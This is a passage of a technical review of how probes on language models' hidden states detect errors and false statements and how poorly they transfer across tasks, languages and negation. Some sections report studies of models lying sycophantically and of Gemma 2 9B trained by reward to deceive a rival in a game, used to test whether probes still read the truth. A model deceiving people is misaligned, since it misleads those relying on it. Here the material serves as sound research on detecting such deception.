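A probe trained on token probabilities also transferred poorly, even though sequence probability, which needs no training, was the strongest score on short answers. Evidently the probe transferred poorly because of the weights it had learned, since the probabilities themselves were still useful.

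More complicated probes didn't help. A linear probe trained by gradient descent transferred about as well as SAPLMA's network, though linear probes fitted with an exact formula did worse, both on the original dataset and on new data. More training data helped only slightly. Quadrupling the training set to 7,200 answers raised Llama's PRR from 0.36 to 0.40 after training on nine other datasets, and from 0.30 to 0.32 after training on another task.

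The choice of label mattered less for short answers than for long ones. Stacey and colleagues also trained the probe on GPT-5's verdicts instead of AlignScore. This raised its PRR, as measured by AlignScore, from 0.52 to 0.56 when the training data came from nine other datasets, and from 0.35 to 0.36 when it came from another task.

### A detector that recognises the task

*Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) had earlier reached an even more negative conclusion. It examined detectors on RAGTruth, which mixes question answering, summarization and turning structured data into text. Llama 2 7B hallucinated in 52% of its answers to questions, 46% of its summaries and 86% of the texts it wrote from structured data.

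The researchers built a naive detector that flags every data-to-text response and nothing else. On the mixed set of three tasks, its AUROC was 0.712, compared with 0.704 for SAPLMA and 0.733 for ReDeEP, a detector that compares how much a model copies from the document with how much its feed-forward networks add. On the separate tasks, ReDeEP scored only 0.395, 0.636 and 0.577, so most of its apparent success on the mixed set could come from telling the tasks apart. Data-to-text prompts are easy to identify from hidden states because they contain a recognisable data format, and a linear probe identified them perfectly.

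None of the detectors worked well on another dataset. After training or tuning on RAGTruth, they had the following AUROCs on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages:

| Detector | AUROC on SQuAD |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression on hidden states | 0.514 |
| Random forest on hidden states | 0.503 |
| SAPLMA | 0.552 |
| ReDeEP | 0.516 |

ReDeEP has no trained classifier, but it has settings to tune. On the Dolly dataset, its AUROC was 0.622 with settings chosen for Dolly and 0.501 with settings chosen for RAGTruth.

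Transfer between RAGTruth's own tasks was mostly close to guessing too. But the logistic regression reached only 0.56 to 0.60 there even when trained and tested on the same task, so its performance had little room to fall. The paper is good evidence that a mixed test set can hide how weak a detector is, but it is less informative about how a detector that works well on one task would do on another.

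### Fewer numbers, better transfer

Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Signals to Transfer*, found that some signals transfer much better than others. They trained linear probes on 19 kinds of input from inside a model, using seven datasets of short-answer, yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. They used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to label the short answers as correct or incorrect, and labelled the rest by comparing them with the reference answers.

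The input that transferred best across formats, called Internal Variance, reduces an answer to three numbers. One is the average output entropy. The other two describe how much the hidden states differ between layers. If uₗ is the average hidden state at layer ℓ, scaled to length 1, and K is the number of layers, then the circular variance is

V = 1 − ‖(1/K) Σₗ uₗ‖

V is 0 if the vectors of all layers point in the same direction. If two layers have perpendicular vectors, the average has length 0.71, so V is 0.29. The third number is a log-determinant like the one in INSIDE, but computed across layers instead of across sampled answers.

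The table gives AUROC for Qwen3 8B when the probes moved to a new dataset:

| What the probe reads | New dataset, same format | New dataset, other format |
|---|---|---|
| Lookback ratios | 0.821 | 0.547 |
| Hidden states averaged over tokens and layers | 0.797 | 0.640 |
| Hidden state at last token and last layer | 0.792 | 0.603 |
| Attention to the two previous tokens | 0.774 | 0.530 |
| Internal Variance | 0.760 | 0.746 |
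| Average probability of the top token | 0.585 | 0.571 |

Lookback ratios were the best input when the format stayed the same but nearly useless when it changed. Internal Variance performed almost as well after the change. Its probe has only three weights, so it has much less room to learn the peculiarities of one format than a probe with thousands. However, it did somewhat worse on the training datasets, where its average AUROC over five models was 0.756, compared with 0.828 for the averaged hidden states.

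The comparison is somewhat unfair to hidden states and probabilities. None of the hidden-state probes used a single middle layer, the choice that transferred best in ProbeDrift. The probability score averages over tokens instead of using the product, which did very well there. Multiple-choice answers had to follow the pattern "Answer: B", so the average may also include tokens the model was always sure of. The ranking of the inputs changed considerably with Gemma 3 12B, and no single input was best for both models.

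Srey and colleagues then pooled the seven datasets, trained new probes on about 7,000 short answers, and applied them to single claims from long texts about people, books, cities and other subjects. The table gives the average AUROC over eight subject areas.

| Score | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on last hidden state | 0.577 | 0.587 | 0.551 |
| Probe on lookback ratios | 0.614 | 0.486 | 0.622 |
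| Probe on Internal Variance | 0.681 | 0.591 | 0.660 |
| Output entropy, no training | 0.682 | 0.606 | 0.662 |
| Semantic entropy, five samples | 0.668 | 0.626 | 0.634 |

The Internal Variance probe still detected false claims to some extent, but output entropy, one of its three inputs, did at least as well on its own. The two measures of variation between layers therefore added nothing here. The labels are less reliable than those for short answers because GPT-5.4 mini judged the claims in these eight areas without reference text. Most claims were true, and only about 5% of the 637 claims in Gemma's texts on books were labeled false.

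### Transfer between sets of factual questions

Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues (2026) report the most favourable results in *DRIFT*. Their detector is a small transformer that reads the hidden states of one layer. They trained it on one of four question sets (TriviaQA, NQ-Open, WebQuestions or MMLU-Pro) and tested it on the others, using layer 19 of Qwen2.5 7B throughout. GPT-4o labelled the answers as right or wrong. The AUROC was between 0.75 and 0.93 for most pairs of datasets.

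When the detector read only the question, before the model had written an answer, most pairs still scored 0.72 to 0.88. Much of the transfer may therefore come from recognising questions that Qwen2.5 can't answer, rather than errors in particular answers.

The shift was smaller than in ProbeDrift, which could explain why these figures seem to contradict it. Three of the four datasets consist of short factual questions without a given text, and the fourth, MMLU-Pro, has multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. A detector trained on TriviaQA and tested on NQ-Open is therefore tested on new questions of a very similar kind. ProbeDrift has no comparable condition, because its only dataset for the same task consists of medical questions. The results of Srey and colleagues fit this explanation, because their hidden-state probes stayed close to 0.80 on a new dataset in the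 same format but dropped to between 0.60 and 0.64 in another format.

The baselines also differ. An AUROC of 0.75 is well above chance (0.5), but semantic entropy scored between 0.74 and 0.81 on the same four datasets and model. The detector's weaker transfer results are therefore no better than those of a method that needs no training, though the detector is much faster. Bhatnagar and colleagues did not compare their detector with sequence probability, the score that beat nearly every transferred probe in ProbeDrift.

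Studies that test probes on unfamiliar data often lack important baselines. Stacey and colleagues reviewed 13 such papers, and no two used the same combination of datasets. In seven of them, the proposed method beat every baseline on unfamiliar data, but none of the seven included both a score based on token probabilities and a simple probe on a middle layer as baselines.

Differences in how answers were labelled explain another part of the disagreement. When GPT-5 judged the short answers in ProbeDrift, the middle-layer probe's PRR was 0.55 after training on nine other datasets and 0.48 after training on three sets of summaries. When AlignScore judged them, the corresponding figures were 0.46 and 0.35. Bhatnagar and colleagues and Srey and colleagues both relied mainly on language-model judges for open-ended answers, so their labels should also make transfer look better.

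Some of the contrast comes only from the use of different metrics. For answers that are simply right or wrong, one version of PRR equals 2 × AUROC − 1, so an AUROC of 0.75 corresponds to a PRR of 0.50. The conversion is rough because ProbeDrift computes PRR differently and uses graded quality scores. Still, the lower end of Bhatnagar and colleagues' range is probably not far from ProbeDrift's results for its mildest shift.

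The studies suggest that a probe usually keeps much of its accuracy on new questions that resemble its training questions in kind and format. It loses far more accuracy when the task changes, and a score that needs no training then often detects errors better.

The transfer results here all come from open models with roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters. Bhatnagar and colleagues found that detection within a dataset stayed about the same or improved as Qwen2.5 grew from 7 to 32 billion parameters, but they tested transfer only on the smallest model. It is unknown whether probes transfer better or worse in the much larger models that most people use.

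### From English to Arabic and back

Translating a question can change every token the model reads and writes while keeping the question the same. Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman (2026), in *CrossHallu*, tested the effect of changing language on six open models that handle both English and Arabic. They translated TruthfulQA into Arabic, kept the 772 questions that were still usable after translation, and had each model answer them in both languages. They also used HalluScore, a set of questions written for Arabic. GPT-4o marked the answers right or wrong.

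The detector measures how much the hidden states and attention weights change from layer to layer, rather than using the hidden states directly. It combines these measurements with summaries of the token probabilities, and a small neural network learns which patterns indicate an error. The table gives the average AUROC over six training runs.

| Training → test | Allam 7B | Silma 9B | Phi-4-mini | Ministral 8B | Qwen2.5 14B | Aya 23 8B |
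|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English → English | 0.699 | 0.700 | 0.673 | 0.715 | 0.698 | 0.829 |
| Arabic → English | 0.573 | 0.439 | 0.660 | 0.664 | 0.597 | 0.573 |
| Arabic → Arabic | 0.647 | 0.789 | 0.776 | 0.794 | 0.706 | 0.760 |
| English → Arabic | 0.507 | 0.433 | 0.780 | 0.634 | 0.667 | 0.734 |
| HalluScore → Arabic | 0.444 | 0.744 | 0.701 | 0.741 | 0.703 | 0.720 |
| HalluScore → HalluScore | 0.636 | 0.632 | 0.570 | 0.691 | 0.762 | 0.798 |
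| Arabic → HalluScore | 0.545 | 0.657 | 0.718 | 0.705 | 0.706 | 0.865 |
| English → HalluScore | 0.577 | 0.578 | 0.636 | 0.671 | 0.682 | 0.756 |

"English" and "Arabic" in the table refer to the two versions of TruthfulQA. Averaged over the six models, training in English instead of Arabic lowered the AUROC on the Arabic questions from 0.745 to 0.626. Training on HalluScore, another Arabic dataset, lowered it only to 0.676. Training in Arabic instead of English lowered the AUROC on the English questions from 0.719 to 0.584.

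Results differed greatly between models. Phi-4-mini lost almost nothing in either direction. Silma, a model optimised for Arabic, fell below 0.5 in both, so its detector tended to give higher error scores to right answers than to wrong ones. Alansari and colleagues suggest that models trained on a balanced mix of languages represent those languages more similarly. Phi-4-mini fits this explanation, but Aya 23, which is also multilingual, dropped from 0.829 to 0.573 on English when its detector was trained on Arabic.

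These results also depend on an adjustment that uses data from the test language. Token probabilities are generally lower in Arabic than in English, so a detector trained on English might flag nearly all Arabic answers as likely errors. To prevent this, Alansari and colleagues rescaled each measurement by its rank within its own set, training or test. The median value in the Arabic test set then becomes the same number as the median value in the English training set.

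The adjustment needs no labels, but it needs a collection of answers in the new language, so a service could not make it on receiving its first Arabic question. In this experiment, the collection was the test set itself. The experiment therefore measures how well a detector transfers after being adapted to the new language, not how well an unchanged English detector works on Arabic.

The HalluScore results are also uncertain because the test set has few right answers. When trained and tested on HalluScore, Phi-4-mini's detector had an F1 of 97.77% in every run, which is the score it would get by flagging all 206 test answers when 197 of them are wrong. With only nine right answers, an AUROC can easily be off by 0.1, so the apparent improvement from 0.570 to 0.718 after training on the other Arabic dataset could be chance.

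### French, Bangla and Amharic

*MULTIHALUDET* (Alvi, Sayeedi and Sayeedi, 2026) extended error detection to French, Bangla and Amharic, for which models have very different amounts of training text. The detector tracks statistics of the hidden states, such as their length and spread, across the layers of Llama 2 7B or Mistral 7B, and combines several classifiers. It had an AUROC of up to 0.986 on English, and the paper reports that detection also works in the other three languages.

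However, the models did not write the answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash translated the questions and stored answers of HaluEval and TriviaQA, and each translation kept the label of the English original. For TriviaQA, the right answer is the reference and the wrong one comes from Gemma 2 2B, a small model. A reference is often just a name, while a model may answer in a sentence, and such a difference in length or style would remain after translation into any language. Similarly, all of HaluEval's wrong answers come from ChatGPT.

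Alvi and colleagues checked 100 translations per language from each dataset and found 96% of them accurate, although they could judge the French and Amharic ones only by translating them back into English. Accurate translation keeps the labels valid but doesn't remove clues in the wording. A detector may thus score highly by recognising the same two kinds of text in several languages. The high scores are weak evidence that it would find the errors a model makes when it answers in Bangla or Amharic itself.

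## Why a probe trained on one task fails on another

When a probe fails on a new task, the hidden states may still contain the information it needs. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) tested probes on Llama 3.1 8B's hidden states as it read statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille." A probe trained on statements about two cities had an AUROC of only 0.57 on statements about five cities, but a probe trained on five-city statements reached 0.82 on the same statements. The hidden states separated true from false fairly well, but along a different direction from the one the two-city probe had learned.

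### A failure in two dimensions

The weights of a linear probe define a direction, and its score measures how far a hidden state lies along that direction. Here, a high score means that an answer looks right. Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, x and y, so that it could be plotted as a point. The table gives three invented examples of where right answers might lie on an old task and a new one. Wrong answers lie at the same points with both signs reversed.

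| Explanation | Right answers, old task | Right answers, new task | Score learned on old task | Its AUROC on new task | Score that works on new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each task has its own direction | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | x | 0.5 | y |
| A general and a task-specific direction coexist | (1, 2) | (1, −2), (1, 0) or (1, 2) at random | x + 2y | 0.67 | x |
| The probe learned a by-product | (1, 2) | (1, −2) | x + 2y | 0 | x |

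In all three cases a straight line can perfectly separate right from wrong answers on the new task, but the old probe's line is at the wrong angle. If each task has its own direction, x is unrelated to whether the new answers are correct, and the probe does no better than chance. If a general direction coexists with a task-specific one, x still helps separate right from wrong answers, but y now varies for unrelated reasons and adds noise.

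A probe may rely on a by-product, meaning something that happens to accompany right answers in the training data. If the by-product accompanies wrong answers on a new task, the probe ranks every wrong answer above every right one. The training data cannot reveal this problem, because there the by-product always accompanies right answers.

### A separate direction for each task

In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) argue that models encode correctness differently in each task. They trained linear probes to detect errors in a model's own answers to seven sets of questions, using a language model to judge whether each answer was correct. Probes trained on any of three general-knowledge sets (TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA) also worked on the other two, while probes trained on biology or maths mostly failed elsewhere. The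 main results come from the last layer of Qwen2.5 7B.

To compare two probes with weights w_A and w_B, they computed the cosine similarity,

cos(w_A, w_B) = (w_A · w_B) / (‖w_A‖ ‖w_B‖)

which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. Most pairs scored below 0.5, but TriviaQA and Natural Questions scored above 0.7. More similar probes also transferred better (r = 0.59), although that leaves about 65% of the variation in transfer unexplained.

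Some of these pairs are partly aligned, so "orthogonal" overstates the difference between them. A cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, whereas two random directions in Qwen's 3,584-dimensional space would nearly always have a cosine within 0.05 of zero.

Azizian and colleagues also trained sparse probes, using a penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values that sets many weights to exactly zero. These probes detected errors as well as ordinary probes did. For most pairs of tasks, the two probes shared less than 15% of the hidden-state numbers they used, compared with more than 30% for TriviaQA and Natural Questions. The low overlap is limited evidence that the probes use different information, because many numbers in a hidden state are correlated and a sparse probe may keep one of them and drop the others.

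In a two-dimensional map of the hidden states, answers grouped much more clearly by task than by correctness. But this grouping does not explain a low AUROC, because shifting all of a task's hidden states by the same amount would not change how a probe ranks that task's answers.

In a more direct test, Azizian and colleagues built a probe for one task by combining the probes for the other six. They used labelled answers from the seventh task to weight the six probes' directions. Even the best combination did worse than a probe trained on the seventh task without this constraint, so the six directions did not contain everything useful for that task.

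They also found that adding up the weights of separately trained probes worked about as well as training one probe on all the tasks. They see this as further evidence that the probes' directions are perpendicular, because overlapping directions would interfere. However, probes that point the same way wouldn't interfere either, because their sum also points that way.

### General and task-specific directions together

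*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel et al., 2026) argues that a general direction may exist even when a probe fails to transfer, because a probe trained on one domain may not find it. The paper proposes that directions that work in every domain coexist with others that work in some, or only one.

Their experiments mostly cover true and false statements and lying, not honest errors. Llama 3.3 70B processed statements whose truth depended on definitions, facts about the world, logic, the content of a work of fiction or ethical judgment. In the test for sycophantic lies, the model answered exam questions, then answered them again after a supposed expert had stated a preferred answer. Switching to the expert's answer counted as a lie, whether or not that answer was correct.

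Within each domain, the probes had AUROCs above 0.95. Probes trained on one of the five kinds of statement also worked on the other four, but they scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies. Part of this gap seems to come from post-training. Probes trained on four of the five kinds scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama, but 0.62 in the post-trained version.

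One probe scored about 0.28 on the ordinary statements, well below chance. It was trained on prompts that instructed the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, then presented true and false statements. True statements were labeled as lies because the user expected falsehoods. These labels reverse true and false, so a probe that partly learned truth from them should score below 0.5 on ordinary statements. The low score may reflect the definition of a lie as much as any change in how the model represents truth.

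A single probe trained on all the domains did about as well in each as the best individual probe. One direction can therefore work for every domain, but this doesn't show that the model has one shared representation of truth. In the sketch with separate directions, x + y separates right answers from wrong ones on both tasks, even though the tasks have nothing in common. Ying and colleagues suggest that their general directions may be mixtures of domain-specific ones.

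They offer better evidence for a range of directions by removing them one at a time. They trained a probe on all domains, deleted its direction from the hidden states, and trained another on what was left. The first direction had an accuracy of 0.85 to 1.00, depending on the domain. After they deleted several shared directions, probes trained on single domains were still accurate in their own domain but close to chance in the others. Probes can therefore find both general and domain-specific directions.

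Ying and colleagues also dispute the use of ordinary cosine similarity. Hidden states vary a lot along a few directions and hardly at all along most others, and weights on the latter barely affect a probe's scores. They therefore weight each direction by how much the test data vary along it:

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / √(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A × w_Bᵀ Σ w_B)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the test hidden states. Take two invented probes with weights (1, 3) and (1, −3). Their ordinary cosine is −0.8, which suggests that they nearly contradict each other. If the first number has a variance of 100, the second has a variance of 1 and the two are uncorrelated, the weighted cosine is 91/109, or 0.83, and the probes mostly agree.

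The weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in transfer between domains, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. This makes the low cosines of Azizian and colleagues weaker evidence for separate encodings. But the 98% is less surprising than it seems, because the weighted cosine equals the correlation between two probes' scores on the test data, and one of those probes was trained on the test domain, where it is nearly perfect. Another probe whose scores agree with it will also do well. The measure also requires labels from the new domain, so it can't predict in advance whether a probe will transfer.

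### Negation

Probes can also fail because they learned something that merely correlates with truth in their training data. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested this by rebuilding SAPLMA for the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA and applying it to negated statements such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Their test measures whether probes recognise false statements, although the title refers to lie detection.

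The table gives accuracy for three late layers. About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would give roughly 0.5.

| Test statements | Negations in training | Last layer | Fourth from last | Eighth from last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | None | 0.826 | 0.821 | 0.810 |
| Negated scientific facts | None | 0.408 | 0.373 | 0.373 |
| Negated scientific facts | Negated company statements | 0.526 | 0.568 | 0.601 |
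| Companies | None | 0.722 | 0.766 | 0.742 |
| Negated company statements | None | 0.555 | 0.460 | 0.431 |
| Negated company statements | Negated scientific facts | 0.567 | 0.629 | 0.596 |

A probe that only detected whether the earth, the sun and orbiting belong together would be right about the original sentence and wrong about its negation. Its accuracy on negated facts would be about 1 − 0.82, or 0.18. The measured accuracies lie between 0.18 and chance, so the probes seem to have learned this kind of association along with other features.

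Levinstein and Herrmann point out that many other properties coincide with truth in such datasets. A true sentence can also be commonly believed, easy to check online, or written in the style of Wikipedia. Researchers can rule out some of these properties with better examples, but not all of them, because they can only label statements whose truth people already know.

Later work suggests that the failure depends on the model and the layer. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negations. Transfer failed on all six topics with Llama 2 7B, but succeeded on four with Llama 3.1 8B and on all six with the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 70B. They conclude that only capable models represent truth consistently. However, they counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, so a probe barely better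 than chance would qualify.

Poulis and colleagues found that in layers 4 to 10 of Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" was nearly perfect on such statements but had an AUROC of about 0 on their negations. By the middle layers, it worked on both. They explain this with two directions from earlier work by Lennart Bürger and colleagues. A general direction separates true from false statements the same way in all sentences, while a second direction reverses when the sentence contains "not". At layer 7, the reversing direction accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and the general one for about 10%. They were equal at layer 12, and the general one dominated after that.

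The choice of layer doesn't explain Levinstein and Herrmann's results, because they used the last layers of an older model. Bao and colleagues' explanation seems more likely for that model.

### Instructions and context

A probe's score can also depend on the text around a statement. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) placed related sentences before the statement they tested. The probes' scores often changed even when the added sentences should have made no difference to the statement's truth.

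Poulis and colleagues found a similar effect when they added only the question "Is the following correct?" For simple facts about cities, the probe directions with and without the question were almost perpendicular in later layers. But such instructions sometimes improved transfer between tasks. A probe trained on arithmetic with two operations transferred poorly to city facts without them but had an average AUROC of 0.96 with them.

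Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, measured how adding a passage of context changes the direction of the difference between a model's hidden states for true and false completions. In early layers, the direction with the passage was nearly perpendicular to the direction without it, and the two became more similar in the middle layers. Passages that contradicted what the model had learned in training changed the direction more than passages that agreed with it.

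However, their measure may not isolate truth. The prompt told the model either to support or to refute a statement. For any single true statement, the true completion is the supporting one, so the difference between true and false completions is also the difference between the two instructions.

### When truth and another label coincide

In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) studied this kind of overlap in a game about deception. A model is given a secret value of 0 or 1 and has to report it truthfully to an ally but report the opposite to a rival. With allies, the true value and the answer the model should give are always the same, so a probe trained only on those conversations could be detecting either one, and more of the same data would not show which.

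Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B with rewards until it deceived rivals every time. With rivals, the required answer is the opposite of the true value, so a probe with an AUROC of a for the true value must have an AUROC of 1 − a for the required answer. At the final layer, a probe trained only on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true value when tested on rivals, and therefore 0.994 for the required answer. A probe trained on conversations with both allies and rivals had an AUROC of 1.000 for the true value on the same hidden states.

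The truth was still easy to read despite the near-zero score, so that score does not show that the model had learned to hide it. The comparison is not quite even because the mixed probe had about twice as many examples. The prompt also stated the secret value, so the probe may have read a stored copy of it. Another version required the model to work the value out. In that version, a mixed probe on a Gemma model that had only been instructed to deceive reached 1.000 in deep layers, while the ally-only probe fell to 0.374.

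Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, applied the same reasoning to error detection. A model usually judges its right answers to be right and its wrong answers to be wrong. A probe trained on correctness may therefore follow the model's judgment instead. To separate the two, Lu asked four models whether they believed their own answers were correct, kept only the confident replies, and sorted the answers into four groups:

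| | Model accepts its answer | Model rejects its answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | A | B |
| Wrong answer | C | D |

If μ is a group's mean hidden state, the directions for judgment and correctness are

W(judgment) = ½[(μ_A − μ_B) + (μ_C − μ_D)]

W(correctness) = ½[(μ_A − μ_C) + (μ_B − μ_D)]

Their sum is μ_A − μ_D, the difference you get by comparing only answers where judgment and correctness agree. A probe's outputs on groups B and C show whether it tracks judgment or correctness.

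Lu first tested a simple correctness probe, the difference between the mean hidden states of right and wrong answers, computed without the models' judgments. The probe transferred between maths problems and questions about film actors, but in all eight tests it ranked wrong answers the models had accepted above right answers they had rejected, with AUROCs of 0.567 to 0.874. In the same tests, the judgment direction predicted the models' judgments with AUROCs of 0.572 to 0.928, while the correctness direction predicted correctness with AUROCs of only 0.167 to 0.441. Even within one subject, the correctness direction's AUROC was below 0.5 in seven of eight tests.

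These figures come only from answers where the model's judgment and correctness disagree, so they don't show how often a probe would fail on ordinary answers. Lu also used differences of means, and a probe optimised to predict correctness might do better. Still, the results suggest that some probes may transfer because they detect the model's judgment of its own answer. Such a probe would work on a new task wherever the model can judge its own answers accurately, but it would miss wrong answers in which the model is confident.

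### Observations that would tell the explanations apart

Before comparing explanations, one has to train a probe on the new task to check that its hidden states separate right from wrong at all. For arithmetic with three operations, preceded by the question about correctness, Poulis and colleagues' own-task probe reached only 0.59 at layer 25. No linear probe from another task could be expected to do much better there. Where the own-task probe works, the explanations predict different results:

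| Observation on the new task | Separate directions | General and specific directions | By-product |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC of the old probe | About 0.5 | Usually above 0.5 | Can be far below 0.5 |
| Probe trained on many other tasks | Still about 0.5 | Much better | Better if the by-product varies among those tasks |
| Old probe after adding old-task examples in which the suspected by-product and correctness disagree | Little change | Little change | Much better |

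The second test has to leave the new task out of training. Azizian and colleagues did this for error detection and found that probes trained on six tasks did much worse on the seventh than a probe trained on the seventh itself. A mixture of 16 small neural networks did no better. This favours separate directions for different tasks, although six tasks may be too few to isolate a general direction. The joint probe of Ying and colleagues doesn't provide this test, because it was trained on examples from every domain.

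Bao and colleagues trained a probe only on simple factual statements, then used it on 20 sampled answers by Llama 3.1 8B to each TriviaQA question. The probe accepted about 93% of the right answers and rejected about 35% of the wrong ones. As a result, 64.1% of the accepted answers were right, compared with 55.3% of all answers. Some of the signal therefore carried over from prepared statements to the model's own errors, which is hard to explain with separate directions alone, but the probe still missed most of the errors.

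In the third test, adding negated company statements raised the accuracy of Levinstein and Herrmann's probes on negated facts from about 0.4 to between 0.53 and 0.60, but this was still far below the 0.8 for ordinary facts. It is likely that either negation was not the only by-product or the older model lacked a consistent representation of truth.

Comparing the directions of two probes is less informative than any of these tests, because probes can differ even when the model is the same. Jayabahu gave Llama 3.1 8B different instructions for the same game and tested two probes on the same conversations with rivals, one trained under the instructions used in those conversations and the other under different instructions. Both probes were perfect on new conversations with allies, but their AUROCs on the conversations with rivals were 0.080 and 0.986.

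## Methods designed to withstand distribution shift

When a probe's direction does not fit a new task, the user often has no labelled answers for finding a better direction. Researchers have tried relying less on the probe in such cases, making hidden states more alike across tasks, and measuring something that changes less across tasks than the hidden states do. They tested these methods on shifts of very different difficulty, so the reported gains often can't be compared.

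### Falling back on sequence probability

In ProbeDrift, sequence probability ranked short answers better than almost every transferred probe, although a probe trained on the same dataset could do slightly better. Stacey and colleagues combine a probe with sequence probability in hybrid back-off, which relies more on sequence probability the further an answer lies from the probe's training data.

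The method uses the Mahalanobis distance, which counts a deviation for more in directions where the training data hardly vary. It ranks the new answer's distance among those of the N training answers and divides the rank by N + 1, which gives a number R between 0 and 1. The weight on sequence probability is

W = R + 0.5 if R ≤ 0.5, and W = 1 otherwise

and the probe gets the remaining 1 − W. With 1,800 training answers, a distance that ranks 360th gives an R of 0.2, so sequence probability gets a weight of 0.7 and the probe 0.3. An answer further out than half of the training answers gets no weight from the probe at all. Even on new questions from the training dataset, the probe's average weight is therefore only about an eighth.

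The table gives the average PRR on the three short-answer datasets.

| Score | Same dataset | Nine other datasets | One dataset, same task | Three datasets, other task | One dataset, other task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability, Llama | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Hybrid back-off, Llama | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Sequence probability, Gemma | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
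| Hybrid back-off, Gemma | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Under the larger shifts, hybrid back-off protects the user from a bad probe but only matches the performance of sequence probability. Under the mildest shift, it improves results with Llama but worsens them with Gemma. The results may be slightly optimistic because Stacey and colleagues used SciQ, one of the three test sets, to choose between two versions of the method.

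On long answers, the fallback is itself no better than chance. Hybrid back-off had a PRR between −0.10 and 0.03 under every shift. Even without a shift, its PRR was 0.20 for Llama and 0.03 for Gemma, compared with 0.32 for the probe alone on both models.

The two scores have different scales, so the method replaces each one with its rank among all the test answers. This means it needs the whole batch before it can score any answer. A service that scores answers one at a time would have to rank them against a stored collection instead.

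### Asking about truth in the prompt

Poulis and colleagues found that a question about correctness sometimes helped a probe transfer from arithmetic to city facts. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) had already used such questions systematically in PRISM, the method they present in *Prompt-Guided Internal States for Hallucination Detection of Large Language Models*. They insert the text into a question such as "Does the statement '…' accurately reflect the truth?" and train the probe on the hidden state at the last token. They assume that a model about to answer this question will represent truth similarly across subjects.

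To find a good wording, they had GPT-4o write ten versions. For each one they computed how much of the hidden states' total variance lies along θ, the difference between the means of true and false statements:

share = θᵀΣθ / (‖θ‖² × tr Σ)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix and tr Σ is the sum of the variances. The share was 7% without a question and 15% with the best version. This step needs labels, and the team used labels from all six topics of the SAPLMA dataset, including those it later tested on. The leak probably matters little, because all ten versions raised the accuracy of a simple probe, from 56% to between 69% and 77%.

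The truth directions of different topics also became more similar: the average cosine between two topics rose from 0.46 to 0.79. When SAPLMA's network was trained on one topic and tested on the others, the question raised its accuracy from 66% to 77% with Llama 2 7B. The table shows the results when the network was trained only on affirmative statements.

| Test statements | Without the question | With the question |
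|---|---|---|
| Negated | 49% | 73% |
| Two statements joined by "and" | 52% | 75% |
| Two statements joined by "or" | 50% | 53% |

These shifts are changes of topic and grammar in prepared text. Another test used Llama 2's own answers to TruthfulQA, with the questions sorted by type. When the probe was trained on the first fifth of the questions, PRISM raised its AUROC on the rest by 0.03 to 0.06. PRISM requires one more pass through the model to process the answer inside the question.

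Because the question prompts the model to judge the text, the probe may partly learn the model's judgment, which is the problem Lu described. But the probe does more than copy the model's reply, since its accuracy was 77%, compared with 62% for choosing whichever of "Yes" and "No" was more probable. Some of that gap could come from the model's general preference for one of the two words, which a better threshold would correct.

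### Jumps in a simulated dialogue

SpikeScore looks at how an error score changes when the conversation continues. Deng, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond In-Domain Detection*, follow the model's answer with 19 prompts that ask it to continue or reconsider, and score all 20 replies with SAPLMA's network. They expect a model that started from a wrong answer to contradict itself more abruptly. If Sₖ is the score of reply k, then

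SpikeScore = maxₖ |Sₖ₊₁ − 2Sₖ + Sₖ₋₁|

Three successive scores of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.3 give 1.3. A steady rise from 0.2 to 0.4 to 0.6 gives 0, and so does a constant 0.9.

Replacing every score S with 1 − S leaves SpikeScore unchanged, so a probe that ranks right and wrong answers backwards on a new task produces the same SpikeScore as one that ranks them correctly. The method depends only on the jumps being larger after wrong answers, but a model that consistently defends its error would presumably produce no jump.

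Deng and colleagues trained the detectors on one of six datasets and tested them on the other five. The datasets cover trivia, common sense, reading comprehension, conversation and two kinds of maths problems, so the task often changes between training and testing. The table gives AUROC averaged over all six choices of training data. These figures are comparable because all the methods were tested in the same way.

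| Score | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.595 | 0.643 | 0.611 | 0.630 |
| EigenScore | 0.646 | 0.696 | 0.664 | 0.694 |
| SAPLMA's network | 0.569 | 0.576 | 0.571 | 0.579 |
| PRISM | 0.695 | 0.703 | 0.703 | 0.707 |
| ICR probe | 0.746 | 0.744 | 0.738 | 0.744 |
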